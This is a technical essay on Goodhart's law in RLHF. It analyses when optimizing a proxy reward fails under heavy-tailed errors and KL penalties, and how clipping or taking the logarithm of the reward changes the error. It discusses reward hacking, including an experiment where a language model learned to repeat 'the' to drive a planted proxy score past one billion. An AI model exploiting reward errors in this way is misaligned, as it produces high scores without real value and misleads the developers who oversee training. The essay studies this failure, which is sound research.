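# Bounding a proxy reward versus bounding the error between proxy and true value

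## Proxy score, true value, error and tails

The people who build an AI system can rarely express what they want from it as a number, so they train it on a proxy, a number that stands in for what they want. A language model learns to raise the score it gets from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. A video site tunes its recommendations to increase watch time. Goodhart's law describes the weakness of proxies, usually in Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

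In the last few years, several groups have proved versions of Goodhart's law. Their results depend heavily on how often the proxy overestimates the true value by an enormous amount. If such overestimates are rare enough, optimizing the proxy very hard still produces what the designers wanted. If they are somewhat less rare, it can produce none of it. An obvious remedy is to reduce the proxy's largest values by clipping it at a maximum, passing it through an S-shaped curve, or taking its logarithm. Whether this helps depends on the difference between bounding the proxy and bounding its error.

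### Score, value and error

Suppose a woman buys houses using a website that estimates prices. The website's estimate for a house is the proxy score, U. What the house turns out to be worth to her once she has lived in it is the true value, V. The error is X = U − V, which is positive when the website overestimates the value and negative when it underestimates it. If the website estimates $520,000 and the house is worth $500,000 to her, X is $20,000. She can look up U for every house on the market, but she learns V, if she ever does, only for the houses she buys.

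The error X is defined as U − V, so changing U without changing V also changes X. The website doesn't generate X separately and add it to the true price. Suppose the website caps its estimates at $1 million. If a house worth $3 million was previously estimated at $3.1 million, its error goes from $100,000 to minus $2 million, even though its true price hasn't changed.

This is obvious with houses but easy to forget in the mathematics, where people usually write U = V + X and treat X as noise from a separate source. The blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a forerunner of the main paper on the subject, concedes that the world may more naturally contain pairs of a score and a value, with X constructed artificially from them. The post still treats X as noise added to the value, calling this relatively natural without saying why.

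### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a quantity is the probability that it exceeds x, for large x. For an AI system, the probabilities come from the base policy, which is the model before optimization (a policy is a probability distribution over outputs). So the error X has a heavy tail if, roughly, the fraction of the unoptimized model's outputs with X above x falls slowly as x grows.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition, under which a tail is heavy if exp(sx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every s > 0. In other words, the tail falls more slowly than every decaying exponential. All other tails are light, including that of the exponential distribution itself, which is a borderline case.

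A power-law tail is a heavy tail in which P(X > x) falls like x to the power −a, where a is the tail index. A smaller index means a heavier tail, and the mean is finite only if a is above 1. Some heavy tails, such as the lognormal's, are lighter than any power law. The lightest case is a bounded distribution, for which P(X > x) is exactly zero beyond some point.

| Distribution | P(X > 10) | P(X > 100) |
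|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 1 × 10⁻²¹⁷⁴ |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Power law, tail index 2, starting at 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

A value above 100 is 100 times rarer than a value above 10 under the power law, and about 10³⁹ times rarer under the exponential. Under the normal distribution, a value above 100 will practically never occur.

The shape of the tails also determines how much V and X each contribute to their sum, U, when U is large. Heights have light tails, so two people whose heights add up to more than four meters are both very tall. Fortunes have heavy tails, so when two people's fortunes add up to a billion dollars, one of them almost always has nearly all of it. When V and X both have tails like the normal distribution, an output with a very high score usually has a good deal of each, because two fairly large values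 are more likely than a single extreme one. When the tails are heavy, either V or X supplies nearly the whole score, and the output's true value is high only if it is V.

The results below concern right tails, where the score greatly overestimates the true value. The left tail of the error, where the score greatly underestimates it, matters once someone transforms the score, as the capped house prices suggest.

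### RLHF and the KL penalty

Most of this theory has one application in view, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the first successful chat assistants. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally they use reinforcement learning to push the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. That score is U. If training maximizes U and nothing else, the policy may exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is the reason that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for the usual precaution: a penalty for moving away from the base policy. With π for the policy in training and π₀ for the base policy, the objective is to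 maximize

E[U under π] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under π of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs y. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The coefficient β sets how much extra score justifies a given departure from the base policy.

Suppose a policy raises the probability of an output from a tiny q under the base policy to α, where α is small but far larger than q. The divergence is then about α · log(α/q). It is roughly proportional to α but grows only logarithmically as q shrinks, which is its most important property here. With α fixed, making the output a million times rarer under the base policy adds less than 14α nats.

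The penalized problem has an exact solution, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read as a Bayesian update, with the base policy as the prior and the score as the evidence:

πᵦ(y) = π₀(y) · exp(U(y)/β) / Z, where Z = E₀[exp(U/β)].

E₀ denotes the average under the base policy, and Z simply makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. Solve the formula for U(y), which gives β log(πᵦ(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z, and put that into the objective. What comes out is

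β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ πᵦ).

The first term does not depend on π, as *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes in its version of the proof. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals πᵦ. So πᵦ maximizes the objective, and the maximum value is β log E₀[exp(U/β)].

For example, suppose the base policy gives a dull answer with score 0 in 99% of cases and an odd answer with score 5 in 1%, and β is 1. The odd answer's weight is 0.01 × exp(5), or about 1.48, compared with 0.99 for the dull one, so after optimization the odd answer appears 60% of the time. This is a large improvement if the score of 5 is accurate, but if it is an error, most of the policy's answers are now ones that the proxy scores wrongly.

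The formula also explains why the exponential is the dividing line. An output with base probability q begins to outweigh all the ordinary outputs combined when U/β exceeds log(1/q), which is about 28 for a one-in-a-trillion output. The score exceeded with a one-in-a-trillion chance is about 7 for the normal distribution in the table, 28 for the exponential and one million for the power law. With β at 1, scores in the normal tail therefore stay below log(1/q), while those in the power-law tail far exceed it. This is why E₀[exp(U/β)] is infinite for a heavy-tailed score at any value of β. The objective then has no upper bound and so no optimum, however large the penalty coefficient is.

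### A high average at almost no cost

Kwa and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

The construction takes a constant c and a threshold t above c. It scales up the probabilities of all outcomes above t by the same factor until they total c/t, and scales down the probabilities of everything below t to make room. The mean rises by at least roughly c, since a probability of about c/t has moved from ordinary values to values above t. By the approximation above, the divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(X > t)). If the tail is heavy, log(1/P(X > t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so this bound shrinks to zero as t rises, while the mean still gains at least roughly c.

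The power law in the table has a mean of 2. With c = 10 and t = 1,000, the construction raises the chance of exceeding 1,000 from one in a million to one in a hundred. Values above 1,000 average 2,000 in this distribution, so the mean rises from 2 to about 22, with a divergence of 0.08 nats. With t = 100,000, the mean is again about 22, but the divergence falls to 0.0013 nats. With t = 10 million, the divergence is under 0.00002 nats, and the altered distribution is almost indistinguishable from the original, except that about one draw in a million exceeds 10 million.

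The same recipe fails for the exponential distribution. With c = 10 and t = 1,000, the mean rises from 1 to 11, but the KL divergence is 9.9 nats. A larger t doesn't help, because log(1/P(X > t)) now equals t and its product with c/t stays at c. Even the smallest KL divergence that gives a mean of 11 is 7.6 nats, which is still large. Theorem 2 of the paper generalizes this result to light-tailed distributions, where a limit on the KL divergence limits the mean, and the gain in the mean goes to zero as the divergence does.

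These statements are about distributions of numbers, but a language model produces text token by token. Theorem 3 extends the construction to language models. This works because, in RLHF, choosing a token simply appends it to the text and the score depends only on the finished text. One can therefore reweight whole texts by a factor that depends only on their score, then derive the token probabilities that generate the new distribution.

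Suppose the true value has a light tail, but the errors are heavy-tailed enough to give the score a heavy tail. Then there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence near zero. Because the divergence is so small, their average true value is no higher than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. "Catastrophic" is a little strong, since the true value ends up where it began, but the developer has paid for a training run that produced no improvement.

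The theorem establishes that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues describe the low-divergence policies as one family among many that score well. They think it more likely that score and divergence both grow during training, which could leave room for true value to grow too. They are more pessimistic about the common practice of holding divergence at a fixed target. In their informal argument, a policy can change the quality of its ordinary answers, the frequency of its reward hacks (outputs with an extreme error) and the severity of those hacks. They argue that when divergence is fixed and the score is already huge, making hacks more severe raises the score most, and the policy loses little score by giving up some ordinary quality to stay at the divergence target.

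Researchers also produced the effect on purpose. They trained Pythia 1B, a small open language model, using a reward model's score as the true value. To make the proxy, they added an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Training adjusted the penalty to target a fixed divergence. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" rather often. Later it wrote little else, while the proxy score passed one billion. Because the researchers planted the error and the outcome depended on the training settings, the run shows that ordinary RLHF training can fail in this way, but is not evidence of how often it does.

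### Light tails and independence

Theorem 4 assumes that X and V are independent under the base policy, that both have light tails, that V has no upper limit, and that U has a continuous distribution. The average true value under the penalized optimum then grows without limit as β shrinks toward zero.

This follows from the formula for the optimum. Since U = X + V, the weight exp(U/β) is exp(X/β) times exp(V/β). When X and V are independent, the optimized policy's distribution of V is therefore the base distribution reweighted by exp(V/β), which is exactly what optimizing V itself would have produced at the same β. The error uses up some divergence and inflates the score, but it does not reduce V. If X and V are both standard normal, each averages 1/β under the optimum, so half of the gain in proxy score is error and half is true value.

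Exponential tails are a borderline case. If the score's tail is exponential with mean 1, E₀[exp(U/β)] is infinite for every β ≤ 1, so there is no optimum at those values and we cannot take the limit as β goes to zero. Taking that limit requires tails thinner than every exponential, such as those of the normal distribution.

### Selecting on a threshold

One can also optimize without a KL penalty by drawing outputs from the base policy and keeping those whose proxy score is at least t. This could describe an agent that picks at random among acceptable actions. Kwa and colleagues examine how E[V | X + V ≥ t] changes as t rises and find the same contrast as with a KL penalty, so the problem is not specific to KL divergence.

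Theorem 5 covers the unfavourable case, in which the average of V among the selected outputs goes back to its unselected average. It assumes that X and V are independent and that V has a finite mean. X must be subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. This is the billionaire property stated formally: for two independent draws, the chance that their sum exceeds x approaches twice the chance that a single draw does, as x grows. V's tail must also be lighter than X's by more than a factor of t, meaning that tᵖ · P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero for some p above 1. If both tails are power laws, V's tail index must exceed X's by more than one.

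The proof groups the selected outputs by the size of V. In nearly all of them, V is ordinary and X is very large. Far out, the heavy tail of X is so flat that X is hardly more likely to exceed t − V than to exceed t, so selecting for scores above the threshold barely changes the distribution of V. The proof can neglect the other cases because it is too rare for V to be very negative, for V and X both to be moderately large, or for V to be near t on its own.

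Theorem 6 gives the favorable case, in which the average of V among the selected outputs grows without bound as the threshold t rises. X and V are again independent, but P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) now goes to zero as t grows, so each further unit of error is much rarer than the last. V needs a finite mean and no upper limit, but its tail can have any shape. To pass the same threshold, an output with V below some level c needs at least one more unit of error than an output with V above c + 1, and for large t that extra unit is extremely unlikely. The share of selected outputs with V below c therefore goes to zero, for every c.

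The exponential distribution falls between the cases covered by the two theorems. If X is exponential with mean 1 and V is standard normal, stronger selection raises the average of V among selected outputs from 0 toward 1, but no higher.

The bounded-error case is simpler. If the error X never exceeds some number B, then a score of at least t guarantees a true value of at least t − B, whether or not the error and the true value are independent.

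A simulation by Kwa and colleagues shows how true value behaves under finite optimization rather than in the limit. They drew the error X and the true value V independently from various distributions and selected the draw with the highest proxy score out of N. They varied N from 1 to 65,536 and ran a hundred trials for each setting. With normal errors, true value rose steadily. With lognormal or Student-t errors, it rose at first, but in five of six settings it began to decline when N was somewhere between a hundred and a thousand, which is a modest amount of optimization. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that the mean is infinite, true value never rose significantly above zero.

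### When the error depends on the value

Theorems 1 to 3 hold whatever the relation between X and V. Theorems 4, 5 and 6 need them to be independent, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this seems to fail in practice. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives a reason to doubt it. Ambitious plans have larger effects, so their true value varies more, and are harder to judge, so the error varies more too. Dependence can occasionally help. For example, a computer can check a formal proof however brilliant it is.

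The reassuring theorems can fail when the error X is not independent of the true value V. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which V is standard normal and X is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is unbiased and light-tailed at every level of V. The score is more accurate than it would be with an independent normal error of variance 4, because the error is zero outside that range, but strong selection on it gives a far worse result. Very high scores now come mostly from mediocre outputs with large errors, so the average true value of the selected outputs no longer goes to infinity. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but it appears to be 1, because outputs near the top of the range need the least error to reach a high score and come to dominate.

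Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study two cases where the goal and the error are dependent. If the two are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance, selection on the proxy still drives the goal to infinity, at a rate that depends on their covariance. In their heavy-tailed case, the goal follows an exponential distribution and the largest errors occur where the goal is smallest. Selecting hard on the proxy then pushes the goal to its minimum of zero, below its average before selection, which is worse than any outcome in Theorem 5. If the goal and the error are independent, selecting on the proxy never lowers the goal's average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had already made the corresponding distinction between a weak law, where over-optimizing is useless, and a strong one,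 where it does harm.

So the dependence between error and true value matters as well as the tails. Kwa and colleagues cite dependence to explain why earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimizing small reward models too hard lowered true performance, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seem to have light tails. A light-tailed error is reassuring if it is also independent of true value. If the score is heavy-tailed, the KL penalty fails whatever the dependence.

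### Finite outputs

One technical objection is that the definition of a heavy tail, read literally, never applies to any real system. A language model with a limited context window can produce only finitely many texts, so their scores have a maximum. The distribution of scores is therefore bounded, and a bounded distribution cannot be heavy-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues answer this in a footnote, where they treat a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. This seems right, because a bound doesn't protect against failures that occur at scores far below it. If a score follows the power law in the table up to one billion and then stops, the construction behind Theorem 1 still works for every threshold well below one billion, and the divergence is already negligible at the higher of those thresholds.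 A penalized optimum does exist in that case, but with β at 1 it consists almost entirely of outputs near the maximum.

Whether the tails are heavy can be tested by measurement, but this is hard because even a text of modest length can take more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B, but its scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens were more ambiguous. A search for adversarial inputs found high-scoring strings, but they were so improbable that using the best of them 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the score by only about 0.02, which is the opposite of what Theorem 1 requires. Kwa and colleagues infer light-tailed errors from the light-tailed scores, but note that U can have a light tail when X and V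 both have heavy ones, a case they consider unusual.

Kwa and colleagues also expect that later sources of reward may well be heavy-tailed, as many quantities in the real world are. If heavy tails cause the problem, bounding the score seems to be a remedy, and it takes one line of code. They note that a light-tailed or bounded reward function prevents catastrophic Goodhart, though they also mention a stock-trading agent that a bounded reward would mislead.

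## Clipping a score while the true value is unbounded

A ceiling of c leaves scores below c alone and replaces every higher score with c. Training then maximizes min(U, c) instead of U, while the true value V stays as it was. Write X′ for the error of the clipped score:

X′ = min(U, c) − V.

Since min(U, c) is never more than U, X′ is never more than the original error X. So a ceiling can only shrink overestimates and enlarge underestimates. The size of the underestimates depends on V, and many things people want have no natural upper limit. The blog post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier version of the paper by Kwa and colleagues, lists wealth and the returns on financial assets among the quantities with heavy tails.

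### Underestimates

The clipped score is at most c, so it underestimates any output worth more than x + c by more than x. Therefore

P(−X′ > x) ≥ P(V > x + c).

The constant c shifts the tail of V without making it lighter. If V has a power-law tail with index a, the tail of the underestimates is at least as heavy. Raising the ceiling only makes large underestimates begin at a higher value of V.

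Suppose V follows the power law used earlier, with index 2 and starting at 1, and the original score is perfect, so U = V for every output. Clipping the score at 10 makes it wrong for 1% of outputs. It underestimates one output in 10,000 by more than 90, and one in a million by more than 990. The underestimate averages only 0.1 across all outputs, but clipping has given it a power-law tail and infinite variance.

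These underestimates can make the policy miss valuable outputs, but they don't push it toward bad ones. An output worth 11 and an output worth 11,000 both score 10, so training doesn't favor the second.

### Overestimates

If V is never below −L, then X′ is never above c + L, so bounding the score also bounds overestimation, the kind of error that Goodhart's law is about. For example, a house is never worth less than $0 to a buyer who can walk away from it, so a website that caps its estimates at $1 million can't overestimate any house's value by more than $1 million.

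However, this bound doesn't improve on our assumption that V is at least −L. With an error of at most c + L, a score of t guarantees only that V is at least t − c − L, and t can't be above c. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes a similar point about the gap between proxy reward and true reward. When rewards are bounded, a constant bound on the gap always exists, but it is useful only if it is informative at the relevant distances from the base policy. Finding an informative bound for a real evaluator is a separate empirical problem.

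The picture changes if the score also has a floor. Kwa and colleagues mention the practice in research on Atari games, where the reward is the change in the game's score, clipped to lie between −1 and 1. With a floor at −c, the clipped score overestimates any output worth less than −x − c by more than x, so

P(X′ > x) ≥ P(V < −x − c).

If V has a heavy left tail, meaning that enormous disasters are not very rare, the error now has a heavy right tail. Suppose one output in a hundred does harm, and the amount follows the same power law as before. Even if the original score was perfect, clipping it at −10 from below makes it overestimate one output in a million by more than 90 and one in a hundred million by more than 990.

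A policy that can choose its outputs directly will still avoid these disasters, because they receive the lowest score available. The floor does more harm when an action's result depends partly on chance. Kwa and colleagues describe a stock-trading agent that would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses if its reward were bounded. Suppose one trade gains $10 with probability 0.99 and loses $10,000 with probability 0.01, while another always gains $5. The first loses about $90 on average. If the reward is the profit clipped to between −10 and 10, the first trade has an average reward of 9.8 and the second has 5, so the agent learns to make the first.

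A floor can also remove the limit on a total reward. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) considers a learner rewarded at each step by the reduction in its loss on a hidden test. When the reward can be negative, the rewards add up to the learner's overall improvement. When the reward has a floor at zero, a learner that alternates between a worse state and a better one is rewarded for every improvement without being penalized for the relapses. Its total reward grows in proportion to the number of cycles, although it ends each cycle where it started.

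### Why the error cannot be independent

Clipping also makes the error depend on the true value, even if the original error was independent noise. If a score has an upper limit and the true value does not, the error cannot be independent of the true value.

If a score S never exceeds c and the true value V has no upper limit, then the error S − V cannot be independent of V. Suppose it were independent, and pick a number m that the error exceeds with positive probability. V exceeds c − m with positive probability because it has no upper limit, so by independence there is a positive probability that both happen at once. But then S, which is the error plus V, exceeds m + (c − m) = c, which is a contradiction.

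The proof uses only the upper limit on S, so it also applies to a five-star rating or a score passed through a sigmoid.

Theorem 4 gives conditions under which true value grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, and Theorem 6 is a favorable result about selecting on a threshold. Both require the error to be independent of V. The clipped score's error depends on V, so neither theorem applies, even though a score with a ceiling and a floor has the lightest possible tails. Theorem 4 also requires the score to have a continuous distribution, whereas clipping gives a positive probability to the single value c.

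Majka and El-Mhamdi do allow dependence in their favorable case, but they assume that the goal and the error are jointly normal, so the score is also normal and has no upper limit. Their condition that the goal has the larger variance ensures that goal and score are positively correlated. Under joint normality, the same straight-line relation holds however high the score is, but clipping makes that line flat at c.

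### Ties at the ceiling

What does strong optimization of a clipped score produce? Under the formula for the penalized optimum, each output's base probability is multiplied by exp(min(U, c)/β) and then rescaled. Compared with an output at the ceiling, an output with a lower score s has a relative weight of exp(−(c − s)/β), which goes to zero as β does. All outputs at the ceiling have the same weight, so they keep the proportions they had under the base policy. The average true value therefore approaches

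E[V | U ≥ c],

the average of V among base-policy outputs whose original score was at least c. If V has a finite mean and the base policy sometimes reaches the ceiling, this is a finite number. So the conclusion of Theorem 4 is false for a clipped score, as well as unproved.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove a related result for Rényi divergences, which can penalize large probability ratios more than KL does. If the top-scoring outputs have total probability p under the base policy, and the limit on divergence from that policy is at least log(1/p), then the base policy restricted to those outputs is optimal. They call this case degenerate and rare in continuous problems, where a single best output typically has probability zero. Clipping makes the case common, because all outputs with scores above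 c then tie for the top score.

The KL penalty preserves the base proportions. Without it, every policy that always reaches the ceiling gets the same score, including one that only repeats a single mistake.

This example uses invented numbers. An output has a true value of 5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so the base policy's average true value is 0.5. The error is independent of the true value. It is 0 with probability 0.99 and otherwise follows a power law with index 2 that starts at 100.

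With a ceiling of 5, all the good outputs (10% of the total) reach the ceiling, along with the worthless outputs that have a large error (0.9%). The average true value of the outputs at the ceiling is 0.5/0.109, or about 4.59. With a ceiling of 100, only outputs with a large error reach the ceiling. The error is independent of the true value, so these outputs are no better than average, and strong optimization gives an average true value of 0.5.

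This can happen with a ceiling far below 100. With a ceiling of 6, an accurate score of 5 is still too low, so only the errors reach the ceiling. The table gives the average true value under the penalized optimum for three ceilings and three penalty strengths.

| Ceiling | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 4.35 | 4.59 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 3.85 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

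At β = 1, the ceiling of 6 works fairly well because the errors score only one point more than the good outputs and are about ten times rarer. As the penalty weakens, the one-point advantage outweighs that rarity. Choosing β well can't make up for a badly chosen ceiling. With a ceiling of 100, no value of β gives an average above about 0.56, because any penalty weak enough to favor the good outputs favors the errors far more.

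### The ceiling as a choice of selection strength

E[V | U ≥ c] is also the expected true value of outputs drawn from the base policy and kept only if their original score is at least c. In the limit of strong optimization, clipping the score at c is therefore equivalent to selecting outputs this way, and a higher ceiling makes the selection stricter.

Theorems 5 and 6 can apply to the original score, though not to the clipped one, and they then describe what happens as the ceiling rises. Both require the original error to be independent. Under Theorem 5, where the error's tail is much heavier than that of V, raising the ceiling eventually brings the average true value back to the base level. Under Theorem 6, where the error's tail is very thin, raising the ceiling increases the average true value without limit.

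In the second situation, a ceiling only does harm. If V and X are independent standard normal variables, strong optimization gives an average true value of 1.32 with a ceiling of 2 and 3.15 with a ceiling of 6. The loss is greater if the score is perfect and V follows the power law with index 2. The average true value is then twice the ceiling, so clipping at 10 gives 20 and clipping at 1,000 gives 2,000.

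In other cases, the height of the ceiling hardly matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 with an independent, exponentially distributed error. They find that beyond a certain point, stronger selection doesn't change the average goal. If the error averages 0.1, their formula gives an average goal of 0.90 for every ceiling of 1 or more. A higher ceiling only makes the optimized policy diverge further from the base policy.

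For heavier-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on selectivity. If the correlation between the score and the goal is ρ, keeping a smaller fraction of outputs than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. This limit is about half of the outputs at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. By the same rule, a developer whose score has a correlation of 0.99 with true value should clip at a level that at least 14% of the base policy's outputs reach. The correlation is measured before clipping, since clipping changes it. This rule of thumb assumes independence, but it suggests that a ceiling intended only to remove extreme outliers may be much too high.

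A low ceiling also limits how much optimization can raise the probability of any output, whatever the value of β. In the formula for the optimum, the weight of an output is at most exp(c/β), while Z is at least P(U ≥ c) · exp(c/β). So the optimized policy makes no output more than 1/P(U ≥ c) times as likely as under the base policy. In the illustration, this factor is about 9 for a ceiling of 5 and 100 for a ceiling of 6. If a disaster occurs once in a million outputs under the base policy, then with a ceiling of 5 it occurs at most about nine times in a million after optimization, however inaccurate its score is.

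*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* proposes capping this ratio as a separate remedy and compares the cap to quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor developed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, as ranked by a proxy. As long as that fraction isn't too small, the quantilizer can't do much worse than the base distribution, even if an adversary chooses the proxy's errors. A clipped score gives the same protection if enough of the base distribution's outputs reach the ceiling. If only one in a billion does, the optimized policy can make a disaster a billion times more likely.

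### What a bounded reward prevents

Kwa and colleagues are right that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. The bound stops the proxy score from rising without limit, but it doesn't guarantee that true value rises above the base policy's level.

Bounding the reward prevents a policy from greatly raising its average score while barely diverging from the base policy, which heavy tails otherwise allow. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of a score confined to an interval of width w can rise by at most w · √(KL/2). In the earlier example, a small change to a power law raised its mean from 2 to about 22 with a KL divergence of only 0.0013 nats. If the score has to lie between 0 and 100, the same divergence can raise its average by at most about 2.5. With a bounded reward, the objective also has an optimum at every positive β.

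In the earlier illustration, however, where the ceiling is 100, the average clipped score rises from about 1.5 to 100 as β goes to zero, and the KL divergence rises to log(100), or 4.6 nats. The average true value begins and ends at 0.5. Because the score has a maximum, this doesn't strictly meet the definition of catastrophic Goodhart, but the training run has again produced no improvement.

The same distinction applies to the experiment in which Pythia 1B learned to write "the" over and over while its proxy score passed one billion. Kwa and colleagues did not clip the rewards in that run, and they remark that clipping would have prevented the result. Clipping would certainly have prevented a score of one billion, but whether it would also have led to better text depends on how high the ceiling was. If ordinary good answers could reach the ceiling, adding more of the word would earn no extra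 reward, but training would still favor texts stuffed with "the" if only they could reach it.

### Light-tailed scores with heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues inferred light-tailed errors from light-tailed scores. In a footnote, they set aside one exception as unusual, in which the score U is light-tailed but the error X and the true value V are both heavy-tailed.

This may be right for an unmodified score. If V has a heavy right tail and the error is independent of V, the score also has a heavy right tail, because a very large V usually comes with an error of typical size. The exception, a light-tailed score, requires large values of V to coincide with large negative errors that cancel them.

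Clipping creates this cancellation. When an output's true value V is 1,000 above the ceiling, the clipped score's error is −1,000 or lower. So if V has a heavy right tail, a ceiling produces a light-tailed score whose error has a heavy left tail. If V has a heavy left tail and the score also has a floor, the error also has a heavy right tail, which is the side the footnote concerns. A developer who checks a clipped score's distribution will always find light tails, and these give no information about the error.

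A reward model might also compress its scores without anyone clipping them. Suppose that a few answers are worth vastly more than the rest, perhaps because they help a reader recognize a serious illness, and that the model learned from comparisons that record only which of two answers people preferred. Its scores could then easily cover a much narrower range than the true values. Inferring light-tailed errors from light-tailed scores therefore requires assuming that the true value V is light-tailed too. That may be reasonable for most chat answers, but no measurement of the proxy U can confirm it.

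### When the original error depends on the true value

In the illustration above, the error was independent of the true value. In the counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, the true value V is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 only when V is between −1 and 1. The effect of a ceiling on the score then depends on where the ceiling is set. The table compares the average true value after strong optimization in this counterexample with the average when the error is normal with variance 4 and independent of V.

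| Ceiling | Error only when V is between −1 and 1 | Independent error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.98 |

With a ceiling of 1, the score that is exactly right about the best and worst outputs gives the better result, as expected of the more accurate score. With a ceiling of 4, it gives a much worse result than the other score. Outputs truly worth 4 are very rare, so nearly every output that reaches this ceiling is a mediocre one with a large positive error. Raising the ceiling from 1 to 4 more than halves the average true value with this score and doubles it with the other.

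Dependence can also make the result worse than no optimization at all. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical appendix to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, constructs an unbiased error with this property. Roughly, a coin flip determines whether the error adds or subtracts an amount that is larger for worse outputs. The highest scores then come from terrible outputs for which the amount was added. The construction works for any true value that has a finite mean and no lower limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang go further and show that the average true value can fall to minus infinity even if the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every true value.

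A ceiling can prevent much of this harm if it is low enough. Suppose that 99% of outputs have a true value of 1 and no error, while the other 1% have a true value of −100 and an error of 200 or −200 with equal probability. The average true value under the base policy is −0.01. Half of the bad outputs therefore score 100, so with a ceiling of 100, strong optimization produces only these outputs, and the average true value is −100. With a ceiling of 1, the bad outputs that scored 100 tie with the good ones, which are about 200 times as common, and the average true value is 0.49.

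A developer can't tell from the distribution of scores alone that 1 is the right ceiling here. If the outputs that score 100 were worth 100, the distribution would be the same, but a ceiling of 1 would throw away nearly all of the available value. To choose well, a developer has to find out what some high-scoring outputs are actually worth. One way is to draw outputs from the base policy, keep those that score at or above a proposed ceiling c, and have people examine them carefully. This estimates E[V | U ≥ c] directly, but it requires many draws when the ceiling is high. If one output in a million reaches the ceiling, finding a hundred to examine takes about a hundred million draws.

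## Taking the logarithm of a power-law score

With a ceiling of 10, outputs that score 11 and 11,000 earn the same reward. A logarithm also shrinks large scores but keeps them in order, so these two become 2.4 and 9.3. Kwa and colleagues note that a developer can sometimes avoid catastrophic Goodhart by reparameterizing a heavy-tailed reward so that it has a light tail. For a power-law score, the logarithm is the obvious candidate, though the tail it produces is only barely light.

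### From a power law to an exponential

Suppose P(U > x) = x^(−a) for every x above 1. Since log U exceeds y exactly when U exceeds e^y,

P(log U > y) = P(U > e^y) = (e^y)^(−a) = e^(−ay).

This is an exponential distribution with mean 1/a. More generally, a variable has the tail C · x^(−a) if and only if its logarithm follows a shifted exponential distribution (Aban and Meerschaert, 2004, *Generalized least-squares estimators for the thickness of heavy tails*).

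With a = 2, U exceeds 10 once in a hundred outputs, 100 once in ten thousand and 1,000 once in a million. The logarithms of these thresholds are 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9. Each tenfold increase in U adds 2.3 to log U and makes the score a hundred times rarer. The best of a million outputs typically scores around 1,000 before the logarithm and around 7 after it.

The exponential tail of log U is light by the definition used earlier, because exp(sy) · P(log U > y) goes to infinity only for s above a. If log U were normal or bounded, this product would go to zero for every s. Here it does so only for s below a, which limits how weak the KL penalty can be.

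### Roots and other heavy tails

The table compares a logarithm with a k-th root, U^(1/k), for three heavy-tailed scores.

| Tail of U | Tail of U^(1/k) | Tail of log U |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, x^(−a) | Power law with index ka | Exponential, e^(−ay) |
| Lognormal | Lognormal | Normal |
| Stretched exponential, exp(−x^θ) with θ < 1 | exp(−y^(kθ)) | exp(−e^(θy)) |

The lognormal becomes normal by definition. The stretched exponential's tail becomes lighter than even a normal tail, because its tail probability now has an exponential inside an exponential. So a logarithm is enough for both distributions at any strength of penalty.

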